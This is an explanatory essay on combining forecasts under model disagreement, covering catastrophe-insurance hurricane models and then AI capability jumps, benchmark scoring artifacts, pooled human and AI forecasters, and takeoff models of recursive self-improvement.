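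Insurers usually buy these models from specialist firms. One leading firm publishes a weighted average of 13 models, some of which rest on incompatible assumptions. For example, some are based on the view that the quiet hurricane seasons of the 1970s and 1980s were part of a natural cycle that could return, and others on the view that particles in the air caused them by cooling the ocean. Roussos and colleagues object that an average doesn't show how far apart the models are, and that the weights are unreliable. There are at most 120 years of usable records, yet British regulators require insurers to hold enough capital to fail no more than once in 200 years.

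The weights also depend on how the analyst scores the models, and experts disagree about which scoring rule to use. The popular Brier score barely distinguishes between low probabilities. If an event has a true probability of 2%, a forecast of 2% will average 0.0196 and a forecast of 1% will average 0.0197, although an insurer using the lower forecast would charge half as much for the risk.

The alternative, called the confidence approach, builds on work by Brian Hill and has four steps:

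1. Form a series of nested ranges for the probability, from a single best estimate to a range that covers nearly all the models.
2. Assign each range a level of confidence. Wider ranges deserve at least as much confidence as the narrower ones inside them.
3. Decide how much confidence the decision requires. The higher the stakes, the more confidence a cautious person will want.
4. Take the narrowest range at that level and apply a decision rule, such as choosing the option with the best worst case.

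In a simplified example, an insurer considers offering a policy that pays $100,000 if a hurricane strikes Fort Lauderdale in a given year. Ten models give probabilities between 0.61% and 0.92%, and the best-scoring model gives 0.70%. The insurer accepts 0.70% with low confidence, 0.68–0.76% with medium confidence and 0.61–0.91% with high confidence. It judges that the stakes require medium confidence, so it uses the worst figure in that range, 0.76%.

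If the insurer sells twenty such contracts and spreads the cost of holding capital among them, that cost is $250 per contract. Adding the expected payout gives the minimum price:

| Method | Probability used | Minimum price |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 0.72% | $970 |
| Medium confidence | 0.76% | $1,010 |
| High confidence | 0.91% | $1,160 |
| Weighted average, doubled for safety | 1.44% | $1,690 |

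The last row reflects what some insurers already do. They distrust the average, so they multiply it by a safety factor. Managers with little involvement in the modelling often choose this factor without a clear method. The confidence approach replaces it with an explicit decision about how cautious to be, and here it costs customers much less.

The weakest step is assigning confidence. In the example, the insurer assumes that the ten models cover all the major scientific views and bases the confidence levels largely on how many models fall inside each range. If six of the ten were near-copies, a range could get high confidence just because it contained those six. Roussos and colleagues allow for scientific judgement, as when their insurer adjusts the levels because one model was designed for a different region, but someone still has to make that judgement. Bradley, in *Catastrophe insurance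 decision making when the science is uncertain*, argues that most theories of decision-making take the set of projections as given, even though choosing the size of that set is part of making a reasonable decision.

### Reading model results as possibilities

Some philosophers, including Gregor Betz and Joel Katzav, have proposed treating climate model results as evidence of what could happen instead of how likely it is. On this view, a credible simulation of an ocean current collapsing is a reason to take a collapse seriously, but three such simulations out of thirty do not establish that its probability is 10%.

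The climate scientist David Stainforth and others took a similar position in 2007, which Roussos and colleagues discuss. Stainforth's group held that the models depend on one another too much for their agreement to add any confidence. In their view, the range of the models' results shows outcomes that planners should not dismiss, but it is only a lower bound on the uncertainty because further exploration would probably widen it. Betz adds that serious possibilities may lie outside the range.

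The IPCC partly addressed this worry in its 2013 assessment. For quantities such as warming by 2100, it took the range containing the middle 90% of model results and called it "likely" (a probability of at least 66%) instead of "very likely" (at least 90%). Roussos and colleagues would prefer to report uncertainty about the climate separately from uncertainty about the modelling, for example by calling the range "very likely" with "medium confidence".

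Decision-makers need probabilities. An insurer, for example, can't set a price knowing only that a loss is possible. A 1-in-10 hurricane and a 1-in-10,000 hurricane are both possible, but the expected payout on a contract that pays $100,000 if the hurricane occurs is $10,000 for the first and $10 for the second.

This is a strong objection to using possibilities alone, but a much weaker one to the confidence approach, which does produce a price. The insurer chooses the probability behind that price for a particular decision, and the same models could justify a different probability when more is at stake. A critic might still prefer the average if it has predicted better than any single model. Roussos and colleagues reply that past scores rest on too little data to deserve that much trust, and that an insurer who likes the average can centre the ranges on it and widen them as the stakes rise.

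The reply is convincing for hurricanes, where there are records of about 300 storms and the models roughly agree. It is less helpful for an unprecedented event. If the models may all lack the relevant mechanism, even their full range deserves only low confidence, and Roussos and colleagues accept that a high-stakes decision would need a wider range than any the models support, in the extreme case 0% to 100%. With that range, the worst case is certain loss. An insurer can refuse the contract or cap the payout, but a government can't refuse the risk of a collapsing ocean current. It has to justify a narrower range on other grounds or look for precautions that would be worth their cost at most probabilities in the wide range.

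## Sudden jumps in AI capability and how pooled forecasts of them have fared

When models cannot narrow the range for an unprecedented event, a forecaster can look for a base rate, the frequency of similar events elsewhere. A capability jump is a gain in AI capability far larger than the preceding trend implies for the time elapsed. The nearest equivalent with a long record is a sudden leap in some other technology. AI Impacts tried to count such leaps in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020).

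### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts measures a jump by how early it brings progress forward:

size of jump = (new value − last value) / (earlier progress per year) − years elapsed

In the group's example, a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been improving by 2 units a year. An invention now takes it to 800. At the earlier rate, that gain would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the jump is 95 years. For exponential trends, the group compared growth rates instead. They called a jump "large" if it was at least 100 years, and "robust" if they judged the earlier trend clear enough that the new value fell well outside any plausible continuation.

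*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) covers inventions with a reputation for sudden progress. It collects historical data on metrics related to them and checks every data point for a jump. Of the 38 trends examined, in about 21 areas, twelve (32%) had at least one large, robust jump. Ten events, each described in the paper, caused all of these jumps. For example, explosives had taken about a thousand years to go from half as powerful as TNT to twice as powerful, weight for weight, and the first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT.

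On average, each trend had about a 0.1% chance per year of a large, robust jump. AI Impacts treats this as a loose upper bound, because the researchers picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. Only two of the trends concerned AI, and neither had a jump of even ten years' progress. The ratings of the best chess programs rose so smoothly from 1984 to 2018 that a point four years ahead of the trend caught Grace's eye. AlexNet, the neural network that won a famous image-recognition contest in 2012, was only a few years ahead of its trend, although that trend was two years old.

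The 0.1% annual rate applies to a single trend. Across 100 independent trends, the chance of at least one large jump in a given year is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 10%. AI has many benchmarks, so a large jump on at least one of them is much less surprising than a large jump on one chosen beforehand.

A 100-year threshold also suits slow technologies better than fast ones. If a capability doubles every year, it grows about a thousandfold in ten years and about 10³⁰-fold in a century. A three-year jump would be an eightfold gain, which could matter enormously, but the study did not count jumps smaller than ten years. Its base rate is therefore evidence about the most extreme jumps, but almost no evidence about the smaller ones that AI forecasters are more likely to face.

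The size of a jump also depends on how the researcher extends the earlier trend. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size. But warships had been growing faster than exponentially, and if their trend is the right comparison, the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead.

### Jumps, steeper trends and explosions

A jump is easy to confuse with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Suppose a capability has been improving by 10 points a year. A breakthrough could add 50 points at once and leave the yearly rate at 10, or it could raise the rate to 30 with no immediate gain. After two and a half years, the capability has gained 75 points in either case. A forecaster who checks only then can't tell which happened, although the capability would keep improving three times as fast in the second case.

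Grace noticed that 15 of the 38 trends had at least one sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those the change coincided with a jump. Among high-temperature superconductors, for example, a material discovered in 1987 worked at over 90 kelvin, far above the earlier record of about 30, and the record rose to around 125 by 1988. Grace calls the pattern a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump is a reason to expect further fast progress.

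There are exceptions. Nobody built anything taller than the tallest Egyptian pyramid for nearly 4,000 years, or a ship larger than the *Great Eastern* for about 40 years.

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical feedback loop in which AI systems speed up AI research, which produces better AI systems that speed it up further. This differs from a sudden jump in capability, because the loop could begin as a trend that keeps getting steeper, without a jump on any metric, and an AI system could make a huge leap in a field such as protein design without getting any better at AI research.

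Some jumps occur because smooth progress crosses a threshold. Planes got faster every year after 1903, but they couldn't compete with ships for the transatlantic speed record until they could fly about 1,600 miles nonstop. When one did in 1919, it was about four times as fast as the fastest liner. Intercontinental missiles followed a similar pattern in 1957, since a missile can't cross an ocean unless it is extremely fast. Grace thinks someone watching the trends in rocketry could plausibly have predicted that jump. A pool of forecasters who all extrapolated the speed of planes would have missed it.

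### Leaps that come from the scoring

Language models seem to have thresholds of this kind. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. The paper argues that extrapolating the smaller models' performance is not enough to predict such an ability.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), replied that many of these leaps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a model has to produce a ten-digit number and gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others. If only a perfect answer counts, its expected score is p¹⁰. If the score is the number of wrong digits, its expected score is 10(1 − p).

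| Chance of getting each digit right | Perfect answers | Average number of wrong digits |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 60% | 0.6% | 4 |
| 70% | 2.8% | 3 |
| 80% | 11% | 2 |
| 90% | 35% | 1 |
| 100% | 100% | 0 |

The model improves by the same amount in every row, but the share of perfect answers stays near zero and then rises sharply. A small test exaggerates the effect. With 100 questions, a model that gets 0.6% of answers perfect will score zero more than half the time, so it looks as if it can't do the task at all.

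Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on arithmetic with OpenAI's GPT-3 models. When they counted errors instead of perfect answers, performance improved smoothly instead of jumping. When they kept the strict scoring but used many more questions, even the small models did better than chance. They also found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two all-or-nothing metrics.

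Their explanation doesn't fit every case. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, objects that some tasks, including modular arithmetic and translation into phonetic symbols, still show discontinuities. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes during training that appear at the same time in several continuous measures, such as word length and vocabulary. But those models were small, and such changes need not produce a jump in what the best AI systems can do.

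*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) is the most informative reply. The researchers compared models by pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts its training text, and tested them on 12 datasets. On eight, performance improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, which contained exam questions and mathematical word problems, models of every size did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then started to improve. For the exam questions, the pattern remained under a continuous metric, the probability a model gave to the right answer.

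This is good evidence that scoring does not explain everything. However, performance climbed gradually once the loss fell below 2.2, so Du and colleagues found a sudden change in slope, not in level. Such a change can still ruin a forecast. Ten forecasters who extrapolated from models with a loss above 2.2 would have agreed that there would be no progress, and all of them would have been wrong.

A sudden jump can still matter even if it results from the choice of metric. For example, a company that needs all ten digits of an answer to be correct can't use an answer with only nine correct. The work of Schaeffer and colleagues gives forecasters a better quantity to track, the chance of getting each digit right, which may improve predictably while the share of perfect answers still looks flat.

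### From 0.5% to 62.7% in six months

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, shows how much depends on the yardstick. It consists of small interactive games without instructions, and an AI system has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, people solved all 135 games, while the best AI model scored 0.37%. The foundation later revised the best launch score to 0.50%. Scores on its standard test setup then rose as follows:

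| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Best model at launch, March 2026 | 0.50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% |

The second and third scores come from Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, the fourth from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, and the last from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

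By AI Impacts' measure this is a small jump, although it looks as clear as any. The step from 1.5% to 7.8% stands out most. Before it, the best score had risen by one percentage point in at most four months. At that pace, another 6.3 points would have taken about two years. If the earlier rise was exponential, they would have taken six months at most. The last step, from 30.2% to 62.7%, was only three or four months ahead of a straight line through the launch score and the July score. A few months of scores hardly establish a trend, so none of these jumps would count as robust.

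The scoring also magnifies progress. A model's score on each level is the ratio of human actions to model actions, squared and capped at 100%. A model that needs four times as many actions as the human scores about 6%. Halving its actions raises the score to 25%, and halving them again raises the score to 100%. The foundation also planned to stop models at five times the human number of actions, so a model that was slowly getting more efficient could stay at zero on a level for a long time and then suddenly start to score.

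Scores also depend on the harness, the software around the model. The standard harness carries forward only the notes a model saves. Another, the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. Astra scored 99.9% with the adapter. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many people compared that figure with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the standard harness, and so credited the model with a gain that came partly from the test setup. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter, well above its best result on the standard harness.

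The older model had gained from a similar change. OpenAI attributes a threefold improvement to two settings in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports 38.3% with those settings and 7.8% in the official test, a nearly fivefold difference, so the two comparisons may not be equivalent. The model itself was unchanged in both. François Chollet, who created the benchmark, accepted general-purpose settings of this kind as long as testers report them clearly.

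A model can also improve more on one kind of test than it does in general. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 improved on its predecessor by far less on Witness, a private benchmark of similar puzzles, than on ARC-AGI-3, and that it did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. This doesn't show that Anthropic trained the model on the test itself, and The Decoder reports that ARC Prize credited the ARC-AGI-3 gain to stronger logical reasoning.

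Over a similar period, the Capabilities Index, a broader measure that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, stayed close to its trend. Epoch's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) gives the best score as 167, up from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025. That is a rise of about 16 points a year, compared with about 14 a year for the trend since September 2024. Astra was less than two months ahead of that trend.

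The contrast fits what AI Impacts found in older technologies. Counting jumps equal to at least ten years of progress at the previous rate, trends in a single feature of a product, such as the size of ships, had 4.6 jumps on average, while trends in a product's overall performance had 0.3. The 1858 transatlantic telegraph cable was a jump of about 2,000 years for a short message, but a ship would still have been faster for a message of more than about 1,400 words. The question of whether AI capability will jump this year has no definite answer until someone specifies the metric, the test setup and the trend.

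### What pools of human forecasters expected

Pooled forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too low, though there are few resolved questions to judge them by.

An early test was a contest that the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt's group set up in August 2021. Professional forecasters predicted the best scores that AI would reach on four benchmarks by the end of June 2022. Steinhardt reported the results in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022):

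| Benchmark | Pooled forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising images that someone has altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The last row is an overestimate, so the forecasters did not underestimate everything. The first row comes closest to a resolved forecast of a jump. The best score on MATH had been 6.9%, so the pool expected a gain of about 6 points, and the actual gain was more than seven times as large. But at the pace the pool expected, that gain was about seven years of progress, which is below AI Impacts' ten-year minimum.

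The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, was larger. It brought together specialists and superforecasters, people with excellent records on short-term questions, and had them debate their predictions in teams. Four of its questions concerned AI benchmarks in mid-2025. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened:

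| Question | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups thought the olympiad result very unlikely, and AI systems achieved it in July 2025. The specialists did better on all four questions, but they too gave every outcome a probability below 50%.

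How badly this reflects on the superforecasters depends on how independent the four questions were. If they were fully independent, the chance of all four outcomes would be the product of the four probabilities, or about 1 in 30,000. But all four depended on how fast language models improved. If one surprise about that pace was enough to produce all of them, the chance could be as high as 2.3%, the smallest of the four probabilities. The true figure is probably much closer to 2.3%, since a forecaster who misjudges one of these benchmarks is likely to misjudge the rest. The four outcomes therefore amount to roughly one bad miss, which is still a poor result.

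A Google DeepMind system finished one point short of an olympiad gold medal in July 2024, so the gold a year later was more or less what the recent trend implied. The forecasters of 2022 made a serious error in underestimating three years of fast progress, but that is different from failing to foresee a sudden jump.

Later pooled forecasts may have the same fault. The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of AI experts. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), the institute writes that recent benchmark results suggest the panel's median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

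Other well-known pooled forecasts have not resolved. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median date in July 2026 was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". In the institute's survey of April and May 2026, the median expert gave 2050 for artificial general intelligence, assuming it arrives before 2100. The gap between 2028 and 2050 is partly due to different definitions. The institute's is demanding and requires the AI to outperform a very good professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Median dates also don't show whether forecasters expect a jump, because someone who expects steady progress and someone who expects a long plateau and then a leap can both answer 2032.

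At most one of the eight resolved questions in the two tables involved a jump, and none was explicitly about jumps. The results are a reason to adjust pooled forecasts of AI progress upwards on benchmarks like these, but they can't show whether a pooled forecast that gives a jump a 5% chance is well calibrated.

### Pools of AI forecasters

Language models can now make forecasts, and developers can run them as many times as they like. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from a laboratory at the investment firm Bridgewater in which several AI agents each search the news and estimate the probability of an event. A supervising agent then looks for disagreements between them, runs more searches to resolve them, and produces a final estimate.

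Single runs were unstable because an agent might miss a crucial article or settle on the wrong base rate, so combining runs was essential. A plain average was hard to beat. A supervisor model asked to read and evaluate all the forecasts did worse than the average because it gave outliers too much weight. The supervisor helped only when its job was to look up missing facts.

The full system matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, a standard set of questions. On 1,610 harder questions from a prediction market, it was slightly less accurate than the market's prices. But combining its forecasts with the prices gave better results than the prices alone, so the forecasts added information or judgement that the prices lacked. These are the developers' own results, though they also tested the system on live questions so that it could not look up the answers.

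Alur and colleagues found that language models hedge towards 50%, giving perhaps 60% when 85% would be right. Averaging could not remove this error because the runs shared it. The researchers corrected it by moving the final probability further from 50%, which is risky for rare events such as sudden jumps in AI capability.

Using models from different companies helps less than one might hope. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different designs. These were mostly questions with known answers, so the 60% doesn't measure correlation between forecasts, but it is a reason not to count ten leading models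 as ten independent forecasters.

*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests forecasts of scientific progress with CUSP, a benchmark built from 4,760 advances in eight disciplines that became public between January 2024 and March 2026. Six models answered questions about advances that came after their training data ended. The best model picked the method behind an advance from four options 79% of the time. But all six were right only about half the time when asked whether an advance would happen by a given date. Always answering "no" would have been right 57% of the time, although the comparison is loose because the researchers had adjusted the models' scores for a general tendency to say yes or no.

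All six models also predicted dates that were too late, by between 5 and 36 months on average. Pooling would not have corrected this. A simple average of the six figures is about 17 months, which is worse than four of the models managed alone. (This is only a rough guide, because the models did not all face the same events.)

The choice of events in CUSP could by itself produce some of the models' lateness, so the result does not establish that AI forecasters, like human ones, underestimate progress. CUSP has dates only for advances that had happened by March 2026. Suppose a forecaster correctly expects each of 100 possible discoveries to take about three years, give or take two. After two years, perhaps 30 have happened, all earlier than the forecaster's central estimate. A test that includes only those 30 will make the forecasts look far too late, although they were sound. Judging forecasters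 only after a disaster creates the same problem. A fair test would also have to count the discoveries that the models forecast but that never happened.

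## Whether models of AI takeoff can be pooled to forecast a jump

Human forecasters have mostly underestimated AI's performance on benchmarks, but hardly any of their resolved questions were about jumps. Takeoff models look more promising because they describe how a jump could happen. Most of them contain the feedback loop behind the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. But ideas also get harder to find, so each improvement takes more research than the last.

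Let S be the efficiency of AI software. A laboratory that doubles S needs half as much computing power to train a model of a given ability. By one measure that Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) give in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, S rose about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. A simple equation for its growth is

growth rate of S = k × Rʳ / S

where R is research effort and k is a constant. Dividing by S represents the growing difficulty of finding ideas. If research effort grows steadily, S doubles r times whenever cumulative research input doubles.

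As long as people do the research, R can grow only as fast as laboratories hire staff and buy chips. Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and that doubling S doubles research effort. R is then proportional to S, and the equation becomes

growth rate of S = k × S^(r − 1)

If r is above 1, each improvement adds more to research effort than the growing difficulty takes away, and progress accelerates. If r is below 1, progress slows down. Starting from one doubling of S per year, the equation gives:

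| r | Speed of growth after ten doublings | Years to reach ten doublings | Doublings after six years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 4 times faster | 5.4 | 12.9 |
| 1.0 | Unchanged | 10 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 4 times slower | 21.6 | 4.4 |

### Averaging parameters and averaging outcomes

Suppose one model has r = 1.2, another has r = 0.8, and a forecaster trusts them equally. Averaging the parameters gives r = 1.0 and steady growth, which neither model predicts, and rules out ten doublings within six years. A linear pool of the outcomes gives ten doublings within six years a 50% chance, because S doubles ten times in 5.4 years in one model and in 21.6 years in the other. Quantile averaging fails in much the same way as averaging the parameters. It gives the mean of those two times, 13.5 years, but neither model predicts that S will reach ten doublings near then.

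Two models can also have the same r and the same threshold, r = 1, but predict different changes in the speed of growth. In another common version of the equation, S depends only on the total research done so far, and its growth rate is proportional to S^(1 − 1/r). Ten doublings of S then make growth 3.2 times faster if r = 1.2 and 5.7 times slower if r = 0.8.

With r = 1.2, the first version of the equation sends S to infinity after 7.2 years. Real software must hit a limit before then, and where that limit is matters a great deal. If it were at twenty doublings instead of ten, the total gain would be a millionfold instead of a thousandfold, and the extra ten doublings would take only 16 months.

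### The main models

Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about takeoff speeds* (2023) starts from an estimate of the computing power needed to train an AI that can do every cognitive task. Automating only some of the tasks takes less computing power. As investment grows and chips and software improve, AI takes over more tasks, including research on chips and software, which speeds up the automation of the rest. Davidson measured takeoff as the time between AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could do all of them. He gave roughly even odds that it would take less than three years.

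Epoch AI's GATE (2025) puts a similar loop inside a model of the whole economy. Investors decide how much to spend on computing power, automation raises output, and some of the extra output pays for more chips. The model calculates how investment and economic growth change over time under settings the user can adjust.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, assume that AI can already do all AI research, rather than forecasting when it will. They hold the number of chips fixed and draw random values for three inputs: the initial speed-up, r, and the distance to the limits of software. They estimate about a 60% chance that more than three years of progress would happen in under one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would. In the online discussion of the paper, one of the two agreed that the distance to those limits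 is much more uncertain than the simulation allowed. A wider range would put more probability on very dramatic explosions.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, released its current model in December 2025. In it, AI first automates coding, then learns to choose experiments as well as the best human researchers, and then surpasses them. The date of the first stage depends heavily on data from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR defines an AI system's time horizon as the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, the project's Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead put the doubling time of that horizon at 4 to 4.5 months.

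Other work examines whether a shortage of computing power could break the loop. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and a million automated researchers might spend most of their time waiting for it. Suppose the effective number of researchers rises a hundredfold while computing power for experiments stays the same. If labour and computing power count equally and are perfect substitutes, research output rises about fiftyfold. If they combine as a geometric mean, it rises tenfold. If more of one is useless without more of the other, it doesn't rise. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?*, tried to determine which case is closest from how laboratories respond to the prices of the two inputs. One version of their analysis suggested that the inputs are substitutes, and another suggested that they are complements.

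Cunningham and eight other economists give a general condition for "self-sustaining acceleration," in which AI progress speeds up even if the number of researchers and chips stays fixed. Their basic model is the loop above. They add bottlenecks, a separate variable for economically useful abilities, and the revenue that better AI brings in.

| Model | Main question | Most uncertain inputs | Result |
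|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | How long does AI take to go from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks? | Computing power needed for full automation; returns to research | About even odds of under three years |
| GATE | How do automation, investment and growth affect one another? | Computing power needed for automation; how well AI replaces labour | Economic paths under chosen settings |
| Davidson and Houlden | How fast is progress once AI does all AI research? | Initial speed-up; r; limits of software | About 60% for three years of progress in one, about 20% for ten |
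| AI Futures | When does AI automate coding and then research? | Trend in time horizons; skill at choosing experiments | Distributions of dates |
| Whitfill and Wu | Can AI labour make up for scarce computing power? | How far one can replace the other | Inconclusive |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Is the loop strong enough to accelerate by itself? | Effect of better AI on research effort | Not yet, on a rough estimate |

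These results can't be pooled directly because they are estimates of different things. Davidson and Houlden's 60% is the chance of three years of progress in under one year, given that AI has taken over AI research. If a forecaster puts a 30% chance on that takeover happening by 2030, the chance that it happens by then and leads to such a jump is 0.3 × 0.6, or 18%. Pooling the 60% with unconditional forecasts would overstate this chance more than threefold.

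### How far the models agree

Converting everything to the same question would be laborious but possible. A forecaster who then treated the pooled result as good evidence about a jump would still be assuming that the models agree, that their errors are reasonably independent, that they represent jumps well enough, and that the pooling rule suits the reasons for any disagreement.

The models agree that progress accelerates if AI can do the research, the returns are high enough, and nothing else becomes scarce. On Weisberg's account of robustness, this kind of agreement supports the step from a mechanism to its consequence. The models do not agree on whether the real feedback loop meets those conditions.

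Cunningham and colleagues estimate how close the loop is to the threshold. They multiply three numbers, and progress accelerates by itself if the product exceeds 1:

1. **The return to research.** Software efficiency has grown about threefold a year, and so has research effort, measured as a weighted average of staff and computing power. The ratio of the two growth rates is 1, which means that one more doubling of efficiency takes one more doubling of effort.
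2. **The effect of software on capability.** Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to Epoch's Capabilities Index (ECI), which corresponds to a value of 6.5 for this factor.
3. **The effect of capability on research effort.** There is almost no direct evidence for this number, so they calculate how large it would have to be. With the other two at 1 and 6.5, each ECI point has to raise research effort by about 15%.

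The test uses Anthropic's figures. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded. At that rate, doubling software efficiency would raise research effort by just under 50%, but the next doubling would require a 100% increase.

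The fourfold figure comes from a staff survey in the system card for another model, Claude Mythos Preview, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very probably too high. That makes their conclusion look safe. But the estimate of how fast software efficiency grows is also uncertain, and they list several. The table repeats their calculation with four of these, keeping the threefold growth in research effort:

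| Yearly growth in software efficiency | Required gain in research effort per ECI point | Is 9% enough? |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 18% | No |
| 3 times | 15% | No |
| 3.5 times | 13% | No |
| 10 times | 7% | Yes |

The last row needs caution. If research effort has recently been growing faster than threefold a year, which is likely, the return to research is lower and the required gain is higher. A twofold productivity gain instead of a fourfold one would also be only 4.4% per point, too little in every row. Still, published estimates of a single input are enough to move the loop from one side of the threshold to the other. (One "yes" in four rows is not a 25% probability, for the same reason that one climate model in four is not.)

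An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. Suppose productivity rose to 1.5 times its starting level over the first ten points, then to four times that starting level over the last six. The average would still be 9% per point, but the recent rate would be 18%, above the main threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is probably growing. In METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), two of them call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

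The basic disagreement is older than this paper. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill show estimates of r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, with ranges that lie on both sides of 1. They add that the data on research inputs and outputs are poor, so the ranges may not capture all the uncertainty.

### Shared equations, data and authors

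Even if all the models agreed, they would be far from independent. Their central equation, in which new ideas become harder to find as research produces more of them, follows Charles Jones's 1995 model of economic growth. Cunningham and colleagues adapt it explicitly, and the models of Davidson, Houlden and Epoch use close variants.

Many of the same people worked on several of the models:

- Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu wrote the study of compute bottlenecks and are both co-authors of Cunningham's paper. Whitfill also wrote the article on estimates of r with Anson Ho.
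- Basil Halperin, another co-author of Cunningham's paper, worked with Davidson and Houlden on the 2026 theory of feedback loops that the paper builds on. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* also rests on mathematical work by Halperin and Houlden.
- Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu helped to produce both GATE and the estimate that software efficiency triples each year.
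- In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) thank Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, as well as Houlden, Whitfill and others, for comments.

In a small field, modellers normally read one another's drafts, which helps them catch mistakes in algebra. But they also learn to frame the problem in the same way, so a modeller who took a quite different approach would be more useful to the pool than another member of the group.

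One common assumption already looks wrong. Many models combine software efficiency A and training compute T into "effective compute", A × T, so that better software and more chips are interchangeable. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that algorithmic progress has been much faster at large scales than at small ones. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues accept that this shows the simple formula to be misspecified, and illustrate what could go wrong with an extreme alternative:

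capability = min(A, T) × T

With computing power (T) fixed at 10, raising software quality (A) from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising A further, to 1,000, adds nothing, because there isn't enough computing power to exploit the better software. If the world resembled this formula, models based on A × T would all overestimate what automated researchers could achieve with a fixed stock of chips.

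A more hopeful explanation of the same finding is that researchers may have looked for methods that work at large scale because they expected to have more chips each year. If the supply of chips stopped growing, they might instead look for and find methods that work at small scale. The two explanations are hard to tell apart from the historical record because computing power has grown throughout it.

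The models also share a weak measure of software progress. Researchers seldom observe it directly, so they usually take the rise in AI capability, subtract the part that extra computing power explains, and call the remainder algorithmic progress. Beren Millidge has argued that most of this remainder comes from better data. If he is right, future progress depends largely on whether AI can also produce better data, and the past value of r may be a poor guide to that.

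### The two methods in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, used two models to estimate when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do the work of the best engineers at an AI company faster and more cheaply. The first extended METR's trend in time horizons, the length of tasks AI can complete, to the level a superhuman coder would need. The second estimated when AI would reach the top of a benchmark of research engineering tasks, then added time for the gaps between the benchmark and real work, such as handling larger codebases and working without quick feedback. Both forecasts fell in the late 2020s, so the two methods seemed to support each other.

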